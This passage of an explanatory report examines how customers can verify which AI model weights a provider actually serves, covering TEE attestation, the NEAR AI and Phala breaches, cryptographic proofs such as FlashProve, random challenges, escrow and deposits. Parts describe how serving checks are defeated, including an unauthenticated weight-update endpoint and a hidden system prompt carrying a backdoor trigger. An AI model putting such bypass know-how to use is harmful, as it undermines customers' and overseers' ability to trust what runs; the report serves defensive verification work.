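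Sharif's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, covers model identity. A developer would sign the SHA-256 hash of a model's weights and keep a separate signed record for quantisation. The draft also uses the word "attestation", but for statements signed by people or companies. Like the OpenSSF signatures, these statements show which file a developer released but not which file a server has loaded.

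### Attested hosting in November 2026

Smaller hosting companies, including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, have made TEEs a selling point. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) recounts their mixed record in November 2026.

The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the TEE wasn't providing its usual protection. OpenRouter had been sending Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day and sent none after 11 November.

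The hardware worked at NEAR AI, but an attacker got in through the software inside the TEE. NEAR AI served its models with SGLang, which has a control address for updating a model's weights. Data sent to that address can run as code, and NEAR AI hadn't set the password that should protect it. Between 6 and 8 November, the attacker reached one of these control addresses through a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, and ran malicious code.

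A measurement made at start-up doesn't change when somebody later takes over the program. Even without an attacker, an operator that knew the password could use the weight-update function to load new weights into a running server, and the server's start-up measurement would stay the same. A developer that wanted to prove its model hadn't changed would have to remove this function or make the program report every use of it.

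Public code didn't prevent these failures. The software company teemoon had been reviewing NEAR AI's releases since July and warned in August that the control addresses needed no password, but it missed the two flaws that the attacker combined. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a weakness in Venice's encryption. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software these hosts share.

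### The cost in speed

Cai and colleagues measured how much a TEE slows a model down. They ran Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on one Nvidia H100 GPU with and without the TEE.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% fewer |
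| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% fewer |

A user would hardly notice an extra 11 milliseconds. Cai and colleagues argue that providers care most about total output on a busy server, because they charge by the token. With output down 2.9%, a provider with 1,000 GPUs would need about 30 more to do the same work.

These figures are for a model that fits on one GPU. The largest models run on many GPUs that constantly exchange data, and protecting those connections could slow a model down more. Even so, speed is a poor reason for a provider to refuse attestation. Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting a chip, but MIRI notes that they slow a model down by several orders of magnitude.

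### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released an open specification for controlling who can decrypt a model's weights. A developer may want customers to run a secret model on their own machines without being able to copy it. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the specification "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

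Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by Siddique, describes a system in which the weights arrive encrypted. A manifest identifies them and lists the measurements of the serving software that may use them. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, sign the policy. To get the decryption key, a server has to answer a single-use challenge with an attestation. The service checks the attestation against the manifest and releases the key only if the server's measurement is listed, encrypting it so that no other server can read it.

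The manifest ties exact weights to exact software, which a general-purpose loader does not do. The hospital could use the manifest as evidence of which model was running if it could read the manifest and confirm that its endpoint operated under it.

The specification also lets whoever runs the key service switch the model off. A server must renew its permission regularly, and if the permission lapses, it must stop serving the model and erase the key. Like a monthly licence key, this requirement would keep an isolated copy from being truly isolated. A customer such as the Department of War would probably accept this only if it ran the key service itself.

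OPAQUE's public demonstration simulates key release without using a TEE or loading any model weights. In Siddique's run, the service released the key to a server with the approved measurement and refused one with a changed measurement, but both servers were simulated in an ordinary Python program with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. Another 91 checks also passed, but these test OPAQUE's own code against artificial certificates and don't verify GPU signatures.

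The demonstration therefore confirms that the software makes the right decision when it receives the expected inputs, but it does not test whether a real chip would keep the key secret. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. That is more relevant evidence, but it comes from the company that wrote the specification.

### Who must still be trusted

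Attestation replaces trust in a provider's word with trust in whoever makes the chips, holds the machines and approves new measurements.

The chip maker designs the isolation and controls the certificates behind every report. Anyone who obtained a processor's signing key could sign a report with any measurement they liked. As Pogorelec notes, nobody can tell from a valid signature whether it was made by an authorised user or with a stolen key.

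Whoever holds the machine can tamper with it directly. Researchers have published physical attacks on several chip makers' TEEs, and Intel and AMD have responded that their products are not designed to prevent such attacks. The hospital would therefore be safer if an independent cloud company held the machines and kept the developer's staff away from them.

Whoever approves measurements can introduce a new model even if all the hardware works correctly. They also have to withdraw old approvals. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could otherwise start a retired version with a known flaw and use it to get the secrets that version was allowed to decrypt. If the list of approved software never changed, it would become less secure over time.

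A developer that hosts its own closed model usually has possession of the machines and approves the measurements. The hospital would therefore still have to trust the company whose promise it wanted to check, although a public log would let it see any newly approved version. The hospital could rely on the company less by deciding for itself which measurements to accept.

### Attestation and next year's model

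An attestation can establish which weights a server has loaded today, but not which weights the developer will load in a year. If the hospital stores the attestation report with each letter, it can show an investigator next year which model wrote the letter.

The hospital can set its software to accept only one weight hash. If the developer later replaces the model, the server's report will contain a different hash, and the hospital's software will refuse to send any notes. This prevents an unapproved model from writing letters, but it also stops all letters until the hospital tests the new model or finds another supplier.

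If the hospital fixed the serving software's measurement as strictly as the weight hash, every security patch would cause an interruption. It could instead keep only the weight hash fixed and accept new software after someone reviews the changes. The hospital would then depend on the reviewer to notice a new system prompt or an added function for replacing weights.

The hardware will also age. A chip maker may discover a serious flaw in a processor it no longer supports. The developer could still have the original weights and intend to serve them, but reports from its old servers would no longer be good evidence that it was doing so.

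## Proving that an answer came from the committed weights

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) considers how a public agency could show that its software applies the same rule to everyone when it can't publish the rule. If a tax office revealed how it chooses returns to audit, for example, people could learn how to avoid an audit. The paper proposes that the agency commit to its rule in advance by publishing a short cryptographic value, then supply with each decision a proof that the committed rule produced it.

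Similarly, the developer of a closed language model wants to keep its weights secret, while the hospital wants to know that the promised weights produced each letter. A proof of inference could satisfy both, and the hospital wouldn't have to trust a chip maker or whoever holds the server.

### Binding and hiding

Cryptographers call the published value a commitment. They want it to be binding, meaning the agency can't later produce a different rule that fits the same value, and hiding, meaning nobody can work out the rule from the value.

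A hash is binding but not always hiding. Suppose the tax office audits everyone whose deductions exceed a certain whole percentage of their income, and publishes the hash of that percentage. Anyone could hash the numbers from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The office can prevent this by joining a long secret random number *r* to the rule *w* before hashing:

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *w*)

To open the commitment, the office reveals *r* and *w*, and anyone can recompute *c*.

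A plain hash of a new model's file hides the weights well, because nobody can guess billions of them. But if the model were a copy of an open-weight one, anybody could find out by hashing the public files and comparing the results. Adding a random number to the file before hashing would prevent that check, which might benefit the developer more than its customers.

A 256-bit commitment has only 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far fewer than the number of possible weight files, so many files share each value. The commitment binds the developer only because finding two files with the same value is infeasible.

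### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which combines a table of numbers representing the text with a table of weights. In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the result of a matrix multiplication that is much faster than repeating it.

Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a server returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. The checker picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones, computes A(B*r*) and compares it with C*r*.

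| *r* | B*r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Does the check find the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

At least half of the possible lists reveal any given error, so 20 independent checks would all miss it less than one time in a million. Drawing the entries of *r* from a billion possible values instead of two makes a single check miss an error at most one time in a billion.

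The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while one check takes about 50 million. The check works only if the server returns C before it receives *r*. If the server had *r* = (1, 0) in advance, it could put anything in the second column of C and still pass.

This isn't enough for the hospital, which would need the secret weights to compute B*r*. The hospital would also have to exchange messages with the server about every matrix in the model.

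### From a check to a short proof

A zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a proof that avoids both problems. The provider sends a single file, which is small compared with the model and reveals nothing about the weights. The proof is called an "argument" because its guarantee holds only against a provider with limited computing power.

According to *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025), the provider's work is mainly committing to data and proving that this data is well-formed. The fastest systems reduce the work of both with a method called sum-check, which lets someone verify the total of a very long sum without adding it up.

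A small example uses the formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*xy* + *y*. If *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1, the formula has four values, 0, 2, 1 and 6, which add up to 9. The server proves this total as follows:

1. It adds up the two cases of *y* and sends the result, 7*x* + 1. The checker confirms that *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 give 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The checker picks a random value for *x*, say 4, which gives 29. The server sends the formula for *x* = 4, which is 13*y* + 8, and the checker confirms that 8 + 21 = 29.
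3. The checker picks a random value for *y*, say 3, which gives 47. It then computes *g*(4, 3) directly and also gets 47.

A server that falsely gave the total as 10 would need a wrong formula in the first step, such as 8*x* + 1. This agrees with the right formula only at *x* = 0. At *x* = 4 it gives 33 instead of 29, so the server needs another wrong formula in the second step. The direct calculation at the end almost always exposes the false total. Each step halves the number of terms, so a sum of a trillion terms takes about 40 steps.

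Every entry in a matrix product is a sum, so sum-check can cover a whole multiplication. At the end the checker needs one number that depends on the weights, which the server supplies with evidence that it agrees with the commitment. An ordinary hash of the file can't easily support such evidence, so proof systems use commitments that the server can open at a single point. They also add random numbers to mask anything that would reveal the weights.

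To avoid an exchange of messages, the server can use the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which gets the "random" values by hashing everything the server has produced so far. The server can't tailor a formula to the next value, because changing the formula changes the hash. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses this technique to make a provable version of a DeepSeek model.

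### Rounding, nonlinear functions and random choices

These proofs use whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the model's fractions. With a scale of 100, for instance, 0.37 becomes 37. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, which removes the effect of batch size on rounding. But multiplying two scaled numbers gives a result 100 times too large, so the server has to divide by 100, round, and prove that it did both correctly.

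If the server rounds 1,234 ÷ 100 down to 12, it also supplies the remainder, 34. The proof shows that 1,234 = 100 × 12 + 34 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 99. Without the limit on the remainder, the server could claim the answer was 11 with a remainder of 134.

A model also uses functions that aren't simple sums and products, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. One way to prove the server computed these correctly is to list every allowed input with its correct output in a table, then prove that each input-output pair the server used appears there.

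The proof then has to cover the choice of each token. At temperature 0, the server can show that no other token had a higher score. At higher temperatures, the choice depends on a random number, and a provider that could pick this number could generate a hundred letters and send the one it preferred, with a valid proof. Kroll and colleagues discussed a similar problem with the US visa lottery, where applicants need to know that officials didn't repeat the draw until they liked the result. To prevent this, a provider could commit to a secret number *s* in advance, let the hospital choose another number *u*, and use H(*s* ‖ *u*) to make the random choices.

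The proof still uses whole numbers, which can give different results from the faster arithmetic that servers normally use. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the two methods may produce different tokens, and an honest provider then can't prove the answer it sent. The provider could avoid this by running the model with the proof's arithmetic, though probably more slowly. Or the proof could accept any token whose score is close enough to the best, but this would let a dishonest provider influence the wording wherever tokens are nearly tied.

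### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, open-source research software that can prove that an answer came from a particular model with 400 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two dangers the software could address: a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with the model's output on its way to the user.

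Earlier systems were much slower or handled smaller models. According to *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey of the field, a system called zkLLM took about 15 minutes in 2024 to make a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a language model's entire calculation.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only about 17 billion of the 400 billion weights. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the work of making a proof depends on the number of active weights, not the total.

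The provider first takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights. Customers download the 6.5 MB commitment once, and it covers roughly 16 million requests. After the model finishes an answer, FlashProve makes the proof by running the whole text through the model again. It can process all the tokens together this time because the text is already complete.

The weights take up 232 GB even at four bits each, too much for a GPU with 80 GB of memory. FlashProve therefore keeps them in main memory and sends them to the GPU in segments, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, a Chinese news report (杨, 2026). Each proof involves about 2,000 sum-checks.

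Speed depends on how many requests the software proves together. These are the results for one Nvidia H100 GPU with 24 processor cores:

| Requests proved together | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 |
| 24 | 111.2 |
| 64 | 123.3, but unreliable on an 80 GB GPU |

A batch of 24 takes almost four minutes, so a doctor would normally receive a letter before its proof. Each request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words. The proof for a request of that length is 18.78 MB, thousands of times larger than the text but a tiny fraction of the size of the weights. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and needs no GPU.

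Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster in batches of 24 and about 900 times faster on a single request.

### Which parts a computer has checked

Anthropic's AI model Claude did much of the work on FlashProve. Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team also wrote proofs of the main security properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to 杨, Lean files make up 95.2% of the project's code.

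The Lean proofs cover three properties. Completeness means an honest provider can prove a correct answer. Soundness means a dishonest provider has almost no chance of proving a false answer. Zero-knowledge means the proof doesn't reveal the weights.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve includes two programs for checking its proofs. One is written in C++ and meant for everyday use. The other is written in Lean and runs slowly, but the team has proved that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The two programs agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ program is correct, though it could still fail on an untested proof.

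Anthropic doesn't promise that the written paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all match. People still have to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express the intended guarantees. The team also hasn't formally verified the program that makes the proofs. This matters less to the hospital than to the developer, because a mistake in that program can't make a sound checker accept a false answer but could leak information about the weights.

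The company describes the project as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". The evidence so far comes from a model whose weights are public, so a customer could rerun the model instead of relying on a proof. The method would be most useful for closed models, including Anthropic's own.

### What the overhead figure compares

Anthropic says making a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The team's baseline was Maverick running on eight H100s with the serving software vLLM. Pogorelec puts the overhead at about 72 times per GPU across the runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The higher figure is probably the better guide for a large provider, which tries to keep its GPUs busy.

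The comparison is useful but somewhat uneven, because vLLM ran the model in FP8, an 8-bit format, while FlashProve used the public 4-bit weights. A provider that committed to the 4-bit weights would have to serve answers that match them, and the FP8 test doesn't measure how much GPU time that would take. The ratio also counts only GPU time, leaving out the 24 processor cores and roughly 290 GB of main memory that FlashProve needs.

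A company with faster serving software than vLLM would see a higher ratio, because the answer would take less computing time while the proof took the same amount. Longer requests could also change the ratio, but the 1,024-token limit prevents a test on the long documents that many customers send. FlashProve is a first prototype, though, and its developers may be able to make it faster. The ratio is therefore a rough estimate for one model on one type of GPU.

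### Proving a random sample

Few providers would multiply their computing costs by 70 to prove every answer, but they could prove a random sample. If they prove a fraction *f* of their answers, and each proof takes *k* times as much GPU time as the answer itself, the proofs add *f* × *k* times their normal GPU time.

| Share of answers proved | Extra at 70 times | Extra at 95 times |
|---|---|---|
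| 100% | 7,000% | 9,500% |
| 1% | 70% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.95% |

Proving even 1% of its answers would nearly double a provider's computing costs. But a large provider can prove a much smaller share, because the chance of catching a substitution depends mainly on the number of answers checked. For a provider that produces 100 million answers a month, the 3,000 random checks needed to catch a 0.1% substitution rate would add less than 0.3% to its GPU time.

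A proof also settles each case more clearly than a statistical test. The developer can produce a valid proof for any answer that came from the committed weights, even if its wording is unusual, but not for an answer those weights couldn't have produced, however ordinary it looks.

Checks spread across all customers could miss a provider that substituted the model only for the hospital, so the hospital should also challenge some of its own letters. Suppose it receives 1,000 letters a month and ten come from another model. Challenging 300 at random gives it about a 97% chance of including at least one of the ten. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would take about 46 minutes to produce 300 proofs of the maximum length, which would cost about $2.30 at $3 an hour. The hospital would also have to download 5.6 GB of proofs and spend 85 to 105 minutes checking them, depending on how many processor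 threads it used.

The order of events is essential. If the provider knew beforehand which letters the hospital would challenge, it could use the promised model only for those. The provider also has to be bound to each answer before the hospital makes its choice:

1. With each letter, the provider sends a signed receipt containing a hash of the prompt, the answer, the settings and the weight commitment.
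2. After receiving the letter and the receipt, the hospital decides at random whether to challenge them.
3. If it does, the provider must supply a valid proof for exactly what the receipt covers before an agreed deadline.
4. If no valid proof arrives in time, the provider has failed the check.

Without the receipt, a provider that had used a cheaper model could rerun the challenged request on the right one, prove that the new answer came from that model, and claim to have sent this answer originally. The hospital could not disprove the claim.

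The last rule applies even when machines break down. If the contract excused missing proofs for 1% of answers, the provider could replace those answers and blame the machines. Allowing extra time for repairs would be safer, because the provider can make the proof later from the saved text.

Saving the text creates another problem for a hospital that doesn't want the provider to keep patients' notes. The hospital can instead store the notes itself and send the relevant ones again with each challenge. The provider can use the hash in its receipt to confirm that they are the same notes.

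Some researchers reduce the work further by proving only part of each calculation. The provider commits to all the intermediate numbers and then reveals a few steps that the checker picks at random. This can take milliseconds instead of minutes, but each check is less likely to catch cheating.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that a particular set of weights produced a given output from a given input. If the provider adds a system prompt before the doctor's notes, the input includes both. The hospital therefore needs to know what the provider added, or at least that the added text hasn't changed. Otherwise, the provider could insert an instruction to write shorter letters, or even a backdoor's trigger, and still supply a valid proof.

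A provider that wants to keep its system prompt secret could commit to it separately and prove that every input begins with the committed text. It would also need to commit to any adapters and include them in the calculation. Filters that change an answer after the model writes it need their own proof, or the hospital could also ask for the unfiltered text. Under FlashProve's current limit, the system prompt, notes and letter together would have to fit into 1,024 tokens, and many commercial system prompts alone are longer than that.

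If the hospital finds no fault in its 300 challenges, it can be fairly confident that few of that month's letters came from another model, but it can't be sure about any letter it didn't challenge. It could ask for a proof of any answer that will inform a decision with serious consequences. Attestation could provide some evidence for the other answers using far less computing power, and the random proofs would help to reveal a compromised chip.

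The developer can also publish a new commitment. Every later proof would be valid for the new weights, so the hospital has to check which commitment each proof uses. A transparency log would show when the developer introduced the new commitment and whether other customers received a different one.

Renewals are a harder case. Since a FlashProve commitment covers only about 16 million requests, a busy provider might need new ones regularly even if the weights stay the same. A hiding commitment contains fresh random numbers, so two commitments to identical weights can look different. The developer would need to prove that the old and new commitments are to the same weights, without revealing those weights. Without this proof, any routine renewal could conceal a change of model.

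Independent evaluators and regulators face the same limits. Constantin notes that evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that they are testing the model a company serves to the public. They would have to record the commitment with their results for those results to be useful later. A regulator could then ask for proofs of randomly chosen public answers and check that each proof uses the recorded commitment.

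### How long the cryptography lasts

A promise about a model might have to last for decades, and someone may break the cryptography behind it in that time. If people learn how to find two files with the same commitment, a dishonest developer could prepare two models in advance and switch between them. The developer could search for a matching pair by varying the last digits of the weights, which hardly affect behaviour.

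Commitments made before such a discovery are safer, because the developer would have to find a second file that matches a value it has already published. That is usually much harder than preparing two matching files from scratch. In 2004, researchers produced pairs of different inputs with the same hash under MD5, an older hash function, but two decades later nobody had published a practical way to find a second file that matched an existing MD5 hash.

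A flaw in the proof system could let people forge new proofs, but an old proof would still be good evidence if the hospital could show that it dated from before anyone knew of the flaw. If somebody found a way to extract information about the weights from proofs, they could use it on old proofs too, because the developer couldn't recall the copies that customers had saved.

Some proof systems depend on elliptic curves, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. FlashProve uses hash functions instead, and Razzaq reports Anthropic's view that this protects it against quantum computers. Resistance to quantum computers would not protect it from an attack based on new mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used one of the company's models to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme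 designed to withstand quantum computers. They also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use at the time.

In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the two companies said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect any particular weight commitment or proof system. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but both rescheduled their own move to the newer US post-quantum standards for the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

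They also said that the weaknesses don't affect those standards. This is mildly reassuring about hash functions, because one of the standards is a signature scheme built entirely from them. But that scheme doesn't use BLAKE2, the hash function that 杨 says FlashProve relies on. The scheme can remain secure even if people learn to find two files with the same hash, whereas a weight commitment can't.

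A developer could prepare for someone breaking a hash function by publishing several hashes of the same weights, each made with a different function. A substitute file would then have to match all of them. The developer could also publish a newer commitment while the old one is still secure and prove that both contain the same weights. If it waited until someone had broken the old one, outsiders could confirm that the weights were the original ones only if someone other than the developer had kept a copy.

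## What would make the promise binding, and when it should not be

At the end of the year, the hospital might have an attestation report for every letter and a valid proof for each letter it challenged. These would be strong evidence about which weights produced those letters, but no evidence about which weights the developer will load on 1 January. Hashes, statistical tests, attestations and proofs all concern answers that already exist or servers that are already running, while a promise that a model will never change also covers the answers it will give in ten years.

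A single failed check can show that the developer broke its promise, but a developer that has passed every check could still break it later. A long clean record makes good conduct next year more likely, as long as the developer's circumstances stay the same. But another company may buy the developer, or the developer may run out of money. Even Anthropic's promise to preserve weights leaves open what would happen to them if the company ceased to exist.

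To judge what a developer will do, the hospital has to ask what the developer will be able to do and what it would lose by breaking its promise.

### Taking away the ability to change the model

On an attested server, whoever approves new measurements can change the model. The hospital could set its software to accept only measurements signed with a key that no single organisation holds.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide such a key in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. Someone draws the line *y* = 7 + 5*x* and gives each of three people one point on it: (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22). Any two people can redraw the line and see that it crosses *x* = 0 at 7. One person alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross *x* = 0 anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers, and newer methods let the holders sign something together without assembling the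 whole key.

The developer, an association of hospitals and an auditor could each hold a share, and any two could approve a change. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, has a similar rule for the naming system's master key. At least three of seven outside volunteers must take part before anyone can use it.

Shared keys work only if the holders are independent and careful. The thieves who robbed Radiant had obtained several of its keys, and a developer could pressure an auditor whose fees it pays. Requiring all three signatures would make collusion harder, but one absent holder could then block an urgent security patch. The keys also control only this service, so the developer could shut it down and offer a different model at another address.

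Escrow makes sure that the customer can get the original model. Businesses that depend on a supplier's software sometimes require the supplier to deposit the source code with a third party, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. A developer could deposit its weights, chat template and serving software, to be released on the same terms or if it changes the model. The escrow agent should run the model on the day of the deposit and compare the file's hash with the published weight commitment, so that any missing file is discovered before the hospital needs it.

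American bankruptcy law makes escrow more useful than a promise of continued service. A bankrupt company can usually abandon contracts it hasn't finished performing, which leaves customers to claim damages alongside its other creditors. But customers with a licence to use its intellectual property can choose to keep that licence, along with rights under a supporting escrow agreement. A hospital with a suitable licence could therefore have a better claim to a copy of the weights than to continued service.

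The weak point is the condition for release. The developer may deny that it has changed the model, and the escrow agent won't want to hand over valuable secrets while the two sides are arguing. The hospital would also need hardware and staff to run its copy.

### Making a broken promise expensive

A developer that can still change the model may decide not to if the change would cost too much. Suppose it deposits a sum of money *D* with a third party and forfeits it if anyone shows that it replaced the model. Let *G* be the developer's gain from switching and *d* the chance that somebody detects the switch. A developer that cares only about money will keep its promise if

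*d* × *D* > *G*

If switching to a cheaper model would save the developer $2 million and getting caught would forfeit a $5 million deposit, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter the switch, because the expected loss is $2.5 million. At 30%, the expected loss is only $1.5 million, so the developer switches.

| Chance of detection | Deposit needed to outweigh a $2 million gain |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than $2.2 million |
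| 50% | More than $4 million |
| 10% | More than $20 million |
| 1% | More than $200 million |

Lost customers would add to the penalty, so a developer with a valuable reputation could deposit less. False alarms have the opposite effect. If an honest developer has a chance *a* of losing its deposit through a mistaken accusation, honesty costs it *a* × *D* on average, and the condition becomes

(*d* − *a*) × *D* > *G*

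If a statistical audit detects a switch 33% of the time and has a 5% false-alarm rate, the deposit has to exceed $7.1 million. An honest developer would then expect to lose about $357,000 to false alarms, which might discourage it from making the promise. Cryptographic proofs are far better evidence. If random challenges catch the switch 97% of the time and never wrongly flag an honest developer, a deposit of $2.1 million is enough.

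The gain from switching can also grow. If cheaper models become available and the saving rises from $2 million to $6 million in three years, the $5 million deposit will no longer deter switching, even if detection were certain. The developer would have to add to the deposit regularly or limit the promise to a few years.

Ethereum already uses forfeitable deposits. The operators who approve new blocks each lock up at least 32 ether, and lose some of it if they sign two conflicting blocks. The two signatures prove the offence, so no court has to decide. A model developer could similarly forfeit its deposit if a receipt it signed for a letter named the wrong weight commitment. But a dishonest developer would write the right commitment on every receipt, so the rules would also have to penalise it for failing to supply a proof.

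If the forfeited money goes to the hospital, the hospital has a reason to make false accusations. The developer could also offer the hospital half of the deposit to keep quiet, much as Schelling's house buyer could be released from his bet for a fee. Paying the money to a charity that has no power to waive the penalty would avoid both problems.

An ordinary contract can set a penalty without a deposit, but the law limits how large the penalty can be. American courts generally won't enforce a fixed payment that is unreasonably large compared with the loss the parties could expect. English courts are more lenient and reject a payment only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. If a secret substitution would cost the hospital $100,000, an American court might refuse to award it $20 million, even though deterring the substitution takes a penalty of that size when the chance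 of detection is 10%.

Consumer-protection law can help customers who are too small to negotiate a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action when an American company misleads customers about something that matters to them. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, promised not to share its customers' personal information. It rented the information to marketers anyway, and later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004 it settled the FTC's charges and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. A company that loses only what it gained, and only when caught, still profits on average from breaking its promises. But the settlement also put Gateway under an order that would have made a second offence more expensive.

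### Announcing every change in advance

A developer can also keep the power to change its model but give up the power to do so without warning. The hospital could set its software to accept only measurements that have been in a public transparency log for at least 30 days. This works like the timelock on an upgradeable contract. The developer can introduce any model it likes, but the hospital has a month to test it or find another supplier.

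Advance notice protects only customers who see it and have an alternative. Together AI's changelog entry about its Mistral switch did not alert customers whose software was already running, so the hospital's software should check the log automatically and alert someone. Urgent repairs would need an exception, as they do in contracts, and a developer could misuse it to make other changes.

### How gambling regulators inspect slot machines

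Gambling regulators have decades of experience checking that software hasn't changed since they approved it. Toms (2023) recounts in *GAT*, a paper from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), that slot machines began to turn into computers in the 1980s. Criminals then found ways to alter the software without the manufacturer, casino or regulator noticing. In response, laboratories began to compute a signature, usually a hash, from the software they had tested. An inspector at a casino can compute the signature of a machine's software and compare it with the laboratory's.

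The comparison is the last step in a long process. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) bars anyone from offering a slot machine to the public without approval, except in an official trial. The state's Gaming Control Board can demand two working models of a new machine and, at the manufacturer's expense, take them apart and destroy components to see how they work. The Board's laboratory then writes an explanation of how the machine operates. The manufacturer must correct any mistakes in it and certify under penalty of perjury that it is accurate to the best of the company's knowledge. A trial in a casino can last 180 days, during which the manufacturer can't modify the machine without written permission.

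Under the regulation, any later change to the "control program" also needs approval. The control program includes the software that generates random numbers, decides who wins and pays out, but excludes artwork, sound and animation unless players need them to understand the game. Nevada has thus settled when two slot machine configurations are materially different, a question Ristea and Mavroudis leave open for AI models. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* add that revisions to approved software typically count as modifications.

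In an emergency, the Board's chair can orally approve a modification needed to prevent cheating or a malfunction. The manufacturer then has 15 days to apply in writing. Nevada's *NRS 463.305* (2020) allows disciplinary action against anyone, including a casino, who operates a machine with an unapproved significant modification.

### When a slot machine reports on itself

The traditional inspection is slow. Toms describes how an inspector takes the machine out of service, switches it off, removes the storage device and computes the signature on separate equipment. Handling can damage the storage device, and the machine may not restart properly. The Game Authentication Terminal standard, or GAT, offers a quicker method. The inspector connects a laptop by cable and has the machine compute its own signature. During the computation, the inspector can start on the next machine.

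Some regulators worry that a hacker could program a machine to return the right signature whatever software it was running. Toms replies that a laboratory tested the signature program before anyone installed it, and that inspectors checked the software when it arrived. But neither check rules out a hacker replacing the software afterwards. Toms also recommends a better safeguard, which is to keep removing storage devices for independent checks. GAT is meant to supplement the traditional method, and Toms warns that it doesn't count as third-party verification.

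A TEE is stronger than GAT in this respect because the running program doesn't control the hardware that signs the report. Both methods still depend on equipment held by the company under inspection. To do the equivalent of removing the storage device, an AI inspector would need access to the server and a way to confirm that customers' requests went there.

Some of the signatures that gambling regulators accept are weaker than any developer should use. *System Verification* (2017), a set of training slides from the US National Indian Gaming Commission (NIGC), lists several secure hash functions alongside older methods such as CRC-16. *Gaming Device Control Programs*, from Ontario's gambling regulator (AGCO), requires machines to show the name and version of critical software with either a hash or a CRC value. A CRC catches accidental damage well, but CRC-16 has only 65,536 possible values,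 and a cheat can easily adjust a program until its value matches the approved version's.

Physical control makes up for some of this weakness. New Jersey's regulator seals machines, and the rules published by Justia let a casino break a seal for a conversion only after at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also check machines at random. If somebody has altered 5% of a casino's machines, checking 60 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered machine.

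The inspectors themselves can be dishonest. Nevada's Gaming Control Board was supposed to find backdoors in slot machines, but in the early 1990s one of its programmers, Ronald Harris, used his position to add one. It made the machines pay out when someone triggered it by inserting coins in a particular sequence.

### What AI auditors would need

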